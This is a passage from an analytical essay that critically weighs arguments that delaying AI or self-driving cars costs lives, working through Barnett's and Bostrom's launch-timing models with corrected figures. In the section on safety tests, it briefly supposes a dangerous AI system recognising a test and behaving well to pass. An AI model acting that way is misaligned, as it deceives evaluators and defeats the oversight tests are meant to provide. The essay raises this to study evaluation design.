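The vaccines had been through human trials, whereas nobody knew whether a computer would ever drive more safely than a person. The FDA had standards for judging vaccines, but NHTSA had none for computer drivers, and the industry had not agreed on any of its own. Car companies were asking roughly to regulate themselves, which nobody proposed for vaccine makers. Vaccines also had no good substitute, while lower speed limits are a cheap and proven way to prevent road deaths.

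The point about trials is the most important of these. An untested automated vehicle, like an untested drug, might not work, and any estimate of the lives lost to delay must allow for that chance. This was a serious problem for such estimates in 2021. Waymo's record since then has made it smaller, at least for Waymo's cars in the places where they drive. Widen's point about substitutes is the same as Koopman's and has the same answer.

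It is less clear that the word "emergency" should matter. Covid was sudden and road deaths have continued for decades, but a person killed in a crash loses as much as one killed by a pandemic. Widen's practical demand does not depend on the word either. He wanted NHTSA to announce a safety standard, such as being safer than a human driver at the time of deployment, before anyone discussed relaxing one. RAND's 10 percent policy is such a standard, and it is stricter than Widen's example.

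## The case that slowing AI costs lives

RAND's model covers self-driving cars, which do one job, and researchers can check its assumptions against crash records. Some advocates of fast AI development apply the same reasoning to AI as a whole, which has many uses and no equivalent of the crash record. Their arguments range from a slogan to an explicit calculation.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

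Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, makes the argument most bluntly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing. He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He says AI could also fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, the public bears nearly all of the loss from a delay.

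Andreessen's manifesto makes the cost-of-delay argument without estimating how many people a delay would kill. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted 113 uses of the phrase "We believe" in its 5,200 words. The manifesto calls deaths from delay murder, but murder normally means killing someone on purpose, and people who want to slow AI are mostly trying to prevent deaths. The claim that "any" slowdown would cause deaths is also too strong, since delaying an image generator would kill no one and delaying a dangerous system might save lives.

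He does give the history of nuclear power as a reason for distrusting caution. In his view, opponents of civilian nuclear energy invented the precautionary principle (the policy of acting against possible harms before anyone has proved them) to stop it, and they caused perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Caution may have done great harm in that case, but to apply the argument to AI, he would have to show that its dangers are as exaggerated as he thinks the dangers of reactors were. He doesn't argue this, and only lists "existential risk" among the bad ideas of a campaign against technology.

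In reply, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question was a good one in 2023, when it was easy to imagine slowing chatbots without slowing medical software. Separating the two is harder if the same general-purpose model writes essays and helps design drugs. The second question applies to every version of the argument that slowing AI costs lives.

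### From the failed car bills to AI law

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, argue by analogy in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). Their article begins with the more than 278,000 people who died in American traffic between 2018 and 2024. In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act. Either would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of automated vehicles, overridden some state rules on their design and performance, and opened a path to selling them nationwide. Safety groups warned that the public would become "crash test dummies", and unions, trial lawyers and insurers also objected. Both bills failed. Frazier and Thierer count only ten cities that had authorised the cars by 2026.

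Their reasoning can be laid out in six steps:

1. Automated vehicles are safer than the average human driver.
2. If Congress had passed either bill, more of these vehicles would have been on the road sooner.
3. So the failure of the bills cost lives.
4. The AI bills now before state legislatures repeat the mistake, because they assume that the status quo is worth keeping and they split a national market among the states.
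5. So those bills will delay AI tools that would save lives.
6. So Congress should stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models.

Frazier and Thierer are careful about step 3. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of the deaths and that nobody can blame opponents of the cars for every one. They claim only that introducing the cars earlier and in more places would have saved many lives, and they call the people who would have been saved an "invisible graveyard." Their number is certainly far below the total of 278,000. Frazier and Thierer also mention that road deaths rose after the bills failed, but the failure can't explain the rise. It left the roads as they were, so at most it could explain why deaths did not fall.

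Step 4 extends the argument from self-driving cars to AI in general. The rules on self-driving cars held back the same technology that prevents crashes, but the state AI proposals, which Frazier and Thierer count at more than 1,500, cover a mixture of subjects, including biased algorithms, automated pricing, chatbot speech, taxes on robots and the practices of frontier laboratories. A restriction on pricing software may be a bad law, but it is hard to see how it would cause deaths. For the argument to apply to AI in general, someone would have to identify the bills that delay a life-saving tool, name the tool and say how long the delay would be.

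The two cases also rest on different evidence. Step 1 is now a claim about a measured record, at least for Waymo's cars, while step 5 is a forecast about tools that mostly don't exist yet. Frazier and Thierer conclude that real-world results should decide policy instead of speculative fears. By that standard, step 5 should count for little until results come in. Waymo's record wasn't available in 2017 either. Frazier and Thierer say that "hindsight" makes the benefit of early introduction clear, but legislators deciding about AI don't have it.

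The laws states have passed delay AI less than the argument implies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents takes staff time, but that duty doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. Frazier and Thierer have a better case against fifty conflicting sets of rules, which could burden developers even if each were mild. That case supports having one set of rules but doesn't settle how strict it should be, and a single federal law could slow AI more than all the state laws together.

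They add an argument about learning that resembles RAND's. Drawing on the writer J. Storrs Hall, they say that overregulation and lawsuits stopped engineers from improving nuclear power and flying cars by learning from their use, and drove talent out of those fields. On this view, delay postpones the benefits and also loses the people who would have improved the technology. They expect China to benefit from American hesitation, and forecast that more than a fifth of the cars sold there by 2030 will be driverless.

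### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Thierer had already attacked a stricter proposal in 2023, in a paper with Neil Chilson against an "FDA for algorithms", an agency that would have to approve AI systems before their release. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, revived the idea in May 2026 while discussing the risk that new models would help hackers. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said the White House was studying a process to release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Days later he retreated, saying nobody in the White House wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). The executive order that Trump signed in June set up a voluntary system, and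 Tech Policy Press noted that its text expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Out of Control responded to Hassett's first remark with the most developed version of the cost-of-delay case against approval. It argues that delaying AI would do more harm than delaying beta blockers did, because a delayed drug hurts people with one disease, whereas holding back a general-purpose frontier model slows progress in many areas at once. Such a model can help to read scans, flag rare diseases, match patients to clinical trials, speed up drug discovery and find security holes in hospital computers. Out of Control also argues that start-ups and university laboratories could not afford the paperwork, though large companies could. It says that anyone who demands that a model be "proven safe" should also say what safety means, how long the proof will take, and how many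 people will go without help meanwhile.

That last demand is reasonable, and any approval system should meet it. The point about generality is weaker, because a dangerous general-purpose model can do harm everywhere at once, just as a useful one can do good. Generality therefore makes both false approvals and false rejections more harmful.

The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models stay in use. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, and a company would need years to find and test a drug even without an agency. It is hard to say how much time an agency adds. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, explains in a draft titled *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments an agency requires,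 and much less from its final decision. Companies run more experiments than they otherwise would, and whether that is wasteful depends on how much the public gains from the results.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the public gains a great deal from FDA regulation. On its reading of the agency's history, the FDA turned a trade in snake oil into a market for drugs that people travel to the United States to obtain, largely by requiring companies to produce evidence before they could sell a drug. Until then, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked, and the institute thinks AI companies are in a similar position now. Debates about AI have concentrated on safety, but the FDA also asks whether a product works, because its risks can't be weighed against its benefits otherwise. The institute wrote that clear evidence of AI's specific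 benefits was lacking. AI models have become much more capable since 2024, but they still have to reach patients and change their treatment to save lives.

This reply to the beta blocker example is stronger than it may seem, because the estimate of how many lives timolol could save rests on a controlled trial, the kind of evidence an approval system demands. Without that trial, critics could not have calculated how many deaths the delay caused. No comparable trial exists for a frontier model, and the AI Now Institute points out that the makers of general-purpose systems rarely make claims specific enough to test. But the reply shows only that testing is valuable, and someone can accept that and still believe that the FDA tests for too long. The institute doesn't estimate how many people died waiting for the knowledge that the agency produced, and Out of Control doesn't put a value on that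 knowledge.

The institute doesn't endorse an FDA for AI either. Many of the experts it asked answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." They thought the FDA's methods suited particular applications much better than the general models underlying them, because nobody can list everything a general model might be used for. Carpenter takes no position on whether the FDA's own system is efficient, but he sees the same difficulty. Drug approval works because there is a definite molecule to test, a known company behind it, and a familiar list of possible harms, such as liver damage, with statistics on each. With frontier AI, it is unclear what the product is, many developers may be able to make one unobserved, and the worst harms may be ones nobody has thought of. These are reasons to doubt that approval would catch the danger, but they don't show that it would lead to many deaths, which is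 Out of Control's complaint.

People who want mandatory testing use the same comparisons for the opposite purpose. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus recalls recommending such testing to the Senate in 2023, perhaps modelled on how the FDA weighs costs and benefits. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs because all are essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly made. He wants the government to test frontier models and to be able to block them, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. But he accepts part of the cost-of-delay argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wants the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster. The two demands are consistent if a bad drug can do only limited harm but a bad model might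 do much more.

Calls to test AI systems before deployment have continued. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had joined the call for such a process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

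Rejecting a formal system hasn't prevented delays, either. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. A regulator with clear tests and a deadline might have been quicker.

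### Barnett's arithmetic

Matthew Barnett's version of the argument includes numbers that the others lack. He has made it mainly to effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them favour delaying AI for safety. Barnett argues that very capable AI could lead to cures for the diseases of old age and perhaps for ageing itself. If a pause set back major medical discoveries by a decade, he says, it could contribute to the premature deaths of "around a billion people alive today".

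A billion is too high, and is best read as a loose way of saying "hundreds of millions". About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year and 620 million in ten years. Deaths would have to average 100 million a year to reach a billion. Elsewhere, Barnett allows for an ageing population, with annual deaths rising from 63 million to about 74 million in 2035, and arrives at 680 million. Even that total counts every death in the world, from the first day of the decade, as one that AI would have prevented.

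He compares the 680 million deaths with the risk that a pause would remove. Suppose that the catastrophe probability (the chance that launching a very capable AI system kills everyone or nearly everyone) is 2 percent, and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause then lowers the risk to each person alive today by one percentage point. But 680 million is about 8.3 percent of the world's population, so each person also runs, on average, an 8.3 percent risk of dying during the pause from something that AI could have cured, which is more than the pause saves them. The same is true of a two-year pause that also halved the catastrophe probability, since about 136 million people, or 1.7 percent of the population, would die during it.

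The break-even risk reduction is how much a delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to offset the deaths it causes. On Barnett's numbers, it is about 0.83 percentage points for each year of pause. One of his critics accepted roughly this threshold, agreeing that a pause that lowers the risk by less than about one point a year is not worth it if future generations are given no weight. The critic disagreed mainly about how much a pause would achieve, expecting it to lower the risk by notably more than that.

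Barnett also suggests that hurrying makes personal sense for anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is fairly low, say below 15 percent. His own calculation doesn't support such a cut-off, because the value of a pause depends on how much it lowers the risk. If a ten-year pause removed a 15 percent risk entirely, people alive today would gain 15 points of safety and lose 8.3 to the delay, so the pause would be well worth it. A pause that left a 40 percent risk unchanged would not benefit them.

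Averaging also obscures a conflict between old and young. A catastrophe would kill people of every age, while deaths during a pause would be mostly among the old. Barnett cites American figures showing that a 25-year-old man has a 4.3 percent chance of dying before he is 45, which he says is close to his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him in the next 20 years. The critic, who was in their mid-twenties, replied that many deaths at that age come from accidents and suicide, which AI might do less to prevent.

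Barnett treats a death from old age as comparable to a death in war because he assumes AI medicine would greatly extend human life. If it only cured particular diseases, it might give an 85-year-old a few more years, while a catastrophe would take sixty or seventy from a child. Counting life-years instead of deaths would then make the pause look considerably better than it does in his calculation.

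### Deaths during a delay and deaths caused by it

None of the four versions establishes how many of the people who die during a delay die because of it. Andreessen speaks only of deaths that AI could have prevented, without asking which ones those are. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge the distinction, but the only figure they give for the harm from delay is all road deaths. Out of Control takes its death tolls from drugs, some of which had been through trials, and gives none for AI. Barnett makes the missing assumption explicit, which in terms of the standard formula amounts to setting the avertable share at 100 percent.

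The freeze on Anthropic's models shows how much that assumption matters. About 3 million people died around the world during those two and a half weeks, nearly all of whom would have died even if the models had been available. Barnett could answer that the relevant deaths come later. If the freeze delayed AI progress as a whole, the eventual cure for ageing will also arrive two and a half weeks late, and the freeze will have killed the people who die just before it comes. Gieringer made the same assumption about drugs. For AI, it requires that the cures will come and reach nearly everyone, and that freezing one company's models delays medicine by the same amount of time, even though other developers carry on working.

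Lower avertable shares give very different results for a ten-year pause. The other inputs in this table are Barnett's:

| Avertable share | Deaths caused by the pause | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 680 million | 8.3 points |
| 50% | 340 million | 4.1 points |
| 12% | 82 million | 1.0 point |
| 1% | 7 million | 0.1 points |

Barnett supposed that the pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. In that case, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevents if AI would have prevented more than about 12 percent of all deaths over the decade. For a two-year pause that lowers the risk by the same amount, the threshold is about 60 percent.

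## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Barnett compares a pause of fixed length with no pause. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of very capable AI to a wide audience, asks how long the best pause would be. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a series of models of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The working paper came out in February and reached readers of Marginal Revolution, the blog Alex Tabarrok writes with Tyler Cowen, through the post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

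Some critics compare AI development to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will eventually die of the disease. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon will soon be available, though the patient may die in the meantime. The patient stands for everyone alive, and the disease stands for ageing and the other causes of death that together kill 170,000 people a day. However, Bostrom's patient has only months to live, while the average person has decades, so the comparison makes launching superintelligence look more urgent than it is for most people.

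Bostrom's models use a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist anyway. In practice, he counts only people now alive and gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, who argued in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Replying to readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. His results therefore concern what would be best for people alive today, as does Barnett's arithmetic.

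### Launching now or never

The first model has only two options, launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, since 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. If *x* is the catastrophe probability, launching raises average life expectancy when

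(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at such a risk, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. The rule compares averages, and at 97 percent the average combines near-certain death with a small chance of fourteen centuries of life. He also notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of people killed. The rule therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, although humanity would survive in the second case.

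The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33 percent. But merely doubting that AI will conquer ageing doesn't justify using the 20-year figure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that success brings 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance that it brings 60. The average is then 194 years, and the limit is still 79 percent, because a small chance of an enormous benefit tends to dominate the calculation when someone maximises an average.

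### How long to wait

The rest of the paper allows a launch at a later date, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Let *P* be the catastrophe probability at the time of launch. A later launch has a lower *P*, because safety work is assumed to reduce the risk at a steady proportional rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is

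*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*) / *m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer. People die at the rate *m*₀, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − *P* of living another 1/*m*₁ years. In return, the risk falls at the rate *rP*, and each unit of risk removed is also worth 1/*m*₁ years. People also live through the extra time itself. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the loss equals the gain:

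*m*₀(1 − *P*) / *m*₁ = *rP* / *m*₁ + 1

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *P* gives the rule. Launch when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*r* + *m*₀)

Bostrom's appendix expresses this rule as a waiting time, *t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ], where *p*₀ is the initial risk. Replacing *P* with *p*₀e^(−*rt*) in the rule gives the same formula.

For example, take *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. A yearly fall of 10 percent makes *r* equal to −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.130, about 19 percent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to get there. Other starting points give these waits:

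| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years in place of the 31. This must be a slip, because it repeats his figure for a starting risk of 80 percent and his own formula gives 31.)

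In the first row, safety researchers make almost no progress. The best course for people now alive is then to launch immediately, even at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, because waiting would hardly reduce that risk and people would go on dying in the meantime. If progress is very fast, the best wait is short because the work is soon done. Long waits are best only when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high. The best launch time therefore depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and Bostrom assumes these rates rather than estimating them.

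The same reasoning gives the break-even risk reduction for each further year of delay, which is roughly *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁. At a risk of 50 percent, a year's wait must lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points to break even, compared with Barnett's figure of 0.83. Bostrom's formula improves on Barnett's by accounting for the fact that someone who dies during a pause loses only a chance of being saved by AI, and a smaller one if the launch is likely to fail. That alone would make the required reduction smaller than Barnett's, but it is larger because Bostrom uses a much higher death rate.

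### A death rate three times too high

A death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, would mean about 560,000 deaths a day in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites in his introduction. The actual rate is about 0.76 percent a year. Using it in the formula lowers the threshold in the example from 19 to 6 percent and lengthens the wait from nine years to 20.

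But an annual death rate of 0.76 percent is too low for later years. A model that counts only people now alive adds no newborns, so its population ages and its death rate rises. If the rate stayed at 0.76 percent, these people would live another 130 years on average. Bostrom's annual rate of 1/40 matches their average remaining life but puts too many of the deaths in the first years, the years that matter for deciding whether to wait.

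Both faults disappear if the death rate starts at 0.76 percent and rises by 3.7 percent a year, which again gives an average of 40 more years of life. The launch rule still works with the current death rate, because a successful launch gives everyone the same 1,400 years regardless of age. In the example, the wait is then about 15 years, and the risk at launch is about 10 percent instead of 19. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the wait grows from eight months to about eight years.

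Bostrom doesn't let the population age in any of his models, though he considers a sudden change in the death rate around the time very capable AI becomes available and points out that the old have less time to wait than the young. Correcting this doesn't overturn his argument, since there is still a date after which waiting does living people more harm than good, but it does weaken his conclusion that the best delays are usually modest.

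### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds further assumptions to the basic model, keeping the death rate at 1/40. They affect the example as follows:

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And moderate risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

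Discounting means caring less about a year of life the later it comes. This adds a discount rate *ρ* to the denominator of the launch rule, which becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀ + *ρ*). Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away, whereas a catastrophe would take away the next few decades.

Discounting has a much greater effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Bostrom doesn't give the 44 percent figure, but it is consistent with his results for the case without safety progress, where immediate launch is best at a 20 percent risk and never launching is best at 50 percent. The 97 percent limit applies only to someone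 who values a year of life in the distant future as much as the next year.

The better life would be after launch, the more eager people are to launch. If it would be good enough, a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With life twice as good after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so with a 3 percent discount rate, even an infinitely good life would not justify a risk above 34 percent in the example.

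If life after superintelligence would be "twice as good", people should be willing to give up half of their remaining time to spend the other half in that better condition. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests that excellent health would make a year at most about 9 percent better for these patients, since they wouldn't trade twelve months in their current health for fewer than eleven in excellent health. Superintelligence might improve life in many ways besides health, so the study doesn't refute the factor of two, but nothing in the paper supports it.

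The last row allows for people who value additional years less when they already expect to live a long time. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which the value of *x* years (after discounting and adjusting for quality) is proportional to *x*^0.74. Doubling *x* then makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable. He takes the exponent from health economics, where estimates range from about 0.65 to 0.85.

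These preferences are only mildly cautious. Someone who held them would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and a doubled lifespan, as Bostrom thinks most people would, but would accept it if winning multiplied their remaining life by 2.6. Even someone at the cautious end of the range would accept it if winning tripled their remaining life. The estimates also come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and people may value their eighth century less than the formula implies. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the picture, but he tested only a narrow range of risk aversion.

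### Old and young, rich and poor

As in Barnett's calculation, old people have more reason to hurry than young ones. Under the basic rule, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year, about that of an 80-year-old American, would want the launch in the example after about four years, when the risk is 32 percent. Someone with a 0.2 percent chance would want to wait 35 years, until the risk was close to 1 percent. The wait would be somewhat shorter if the calculation included the rise in their chance of dying as they aged. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

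Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, a position known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this weighting favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would all prefer one. He anticipates the objection that poor countries have younger populations, and answers that their people still have fewer years left on average.

The best launch date depends on who counts as worse off. Counting the people with the least time left as worse off gives the old more weight and favors an earlier launch, while counting those who have lived the least so far gives the young more weight and favors a later one. Bostrom rejects the second view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that only one of them can have. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it.

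He also rejects a "full cup" view, on which a person gains little from living past about 70. This view would significantly lengthen the best wait, since most of the benefit of curing ageing would disappear. He replies that extra years seem worthless only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would cure. That is a good reply for people who value life as he does. But he gives no numbers for any of these views, so his claim that priority to the worst-off shortens the wait has less support than his other results.

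Bostrom thinks love for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents'.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far, safety has improved at the same rate from year to year. In his most elaborate models, Bostrom lets the rate vary according to whether AGI exists yet. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he does not separate sharply from superintelligence. Before it exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like, so he assumes that risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once it exists but before anyone launches it at scale, they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom divides this second period into four parts. The table applies one version of his schedule to a system that would carry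 a 50 percent risk on the day it is ready:

| Part | Why safety improves at this rate | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can test the real system for the first time | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2 | The easiest problems are solved, but AI helps with the rest | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | Harder problems remain | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | Only slow, fundamental research is left | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

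With the same discounting, quality of life and risk aversion as before, the best pause here is 1.3 years, the exact length of the first two parts combined. After that, the risk falls too slowly to justify more deaths from other causes. Under the basic launch rule, waiting at a 26 percent risk makes sense only if the risk is falling by more than about 6.6 percent a year, and in the third part it falls by only 5 percent. The best pause is under four months if the risk starts at 5 percent and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent.

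Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment. The strategy is less cautious than this makes it sound, because in the example full deployment goes ahead with a 26 percent chance of killing everyone.

The advice to be swift comes from a version in which the decision-maker can also bring AGI forward. In one example, AGI would normally arrive in five years, an immediate launch would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety improves by 5 percent a year until it arrives. Bostrom finds it best to skip the five years and go straight to the 1.3-year pause. This raises the launch risk from 20 to 26 percent, because AI would have become somewhat safer in the skipped years, but fewer people die waiting.

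This result depends on the inflated death rate. At 2.5 percent a year, a person alive today has a 72 percent chance of living through a successful launch if AGI comes immediately, and 68 percent if it comes in five years. With the actual death rate, which rises as people age, the chances are 73 percent and 76 percent, so hurrying leaves fewer survivors. Waiting the five years is still better when the calculation includes Bostrom's discount rate, quality of life and risk aversion. The case for a pause after AGI arrives does not depend on the inflated rate, since a lower death rate only makes the best pause longer.

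Bostrom examines what would happen if medicine improved before launch. If the death rate fell to 0.07 percent as soon as AGI existed, the best pause starting from a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. He thinks such a rapid fall is unlikely because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. He doesn't estimate its probability, although a rapid fall would change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

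Bostrom doesn't apply the same doubt to superintelligence. In all his models, the death rate drops to its new level on the day of a successful launch, as if trials and distribution took no time. A fixed lag of ten years would hardly change the best launch date, because it would postpone the benefits equally whenever the launch took place. But it would make launching less beneficial, because about a fifth of the people alive at launch would die during those ten years at Bostrom's death rate.

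Bostrom also assumes in his models that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. He admits that nobody has such control, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. But he estimates that such a lead lasts only a few months, so a 1.3-year pause would need cooperation between rivals or government action, which he considers riskier.

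### What tests add

A fixed pause makes sense only if the risk is known in advance, and Bostrom's last model doesn't assume that it is. When AGI arrives, its risk could be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. Even a system with a 20 percent risk therefore has an 80 percent chance of passing.

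Such a test is crude but informative. The seven levels average 50 percent, and work lowers the estimate to 40 percent before the first test. Passing that test lowers it to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. The best plan therefore depends on the test results, and the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch, and can raise or lower the risk at launch. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average launch risk from 20 to 17 percent. In another they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because systems that do well no longer have to wait as long as the rest. The overall benefit never exceeds 4 percent, which Bostrom attributes to the tests being rare and insensitive.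 He adds that they are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. They must also be hard to fool, since a dangerous system that recognised a test and behaved well would pass more often than his model allows.

### Binder and Jones

An earlier version of the launch rule appears in a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites. Binder weighed the risk of launching superintelligence against other dangers it could protect humanity from, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The goal in Binder's model is humanity's survival, so deaths short of extinction don't count. If *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when *P* has fallen to *h*/(*r* + *h*). This is Bostrom's rule with *h* in place of the ordinary death rate and no deaths after a successful launch.

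The recommended wait is much longer because extinction is much less likely in any given year than an individual's death. If *h* is 0.1 percent a year and safety improves by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once the risk falls to about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's basic model. Binder also noted that people who care mainly about their own survival would launch too early from humanity's point of view. A new safety technique could then increase the danger by making AI safe enough for a self-interested government to launch, but not safe enough for humanity as a whole.

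The economist Charles Jones's model, as described in Houlden's 2024 summary, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. People can leave AI on for as long as they like before switching it off for good. While it is on, the economy grows unusually fast, but humanity runs a constant yearly risk of extinction. Growth stops once AI is switched off. It is worth leaving AI on until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

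Suppose that AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, so that the ratio of growth to risk is 10, and that a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should leave AI on for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling, they should switch AI off after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. As people get richer, they gain less from further growth and lose more by dying.

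Jones also considers an AI that lowers death rates, and Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the total risk worth taking. A rich person may have little use for more money but can still want more years to enjoy it. Bostrom also assumes that extra years keep their value when he calculates his 97 percent figure, counting the last of the 1,400 years as much as the first.

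## The precautionary case: irreversible loss, future people and consent

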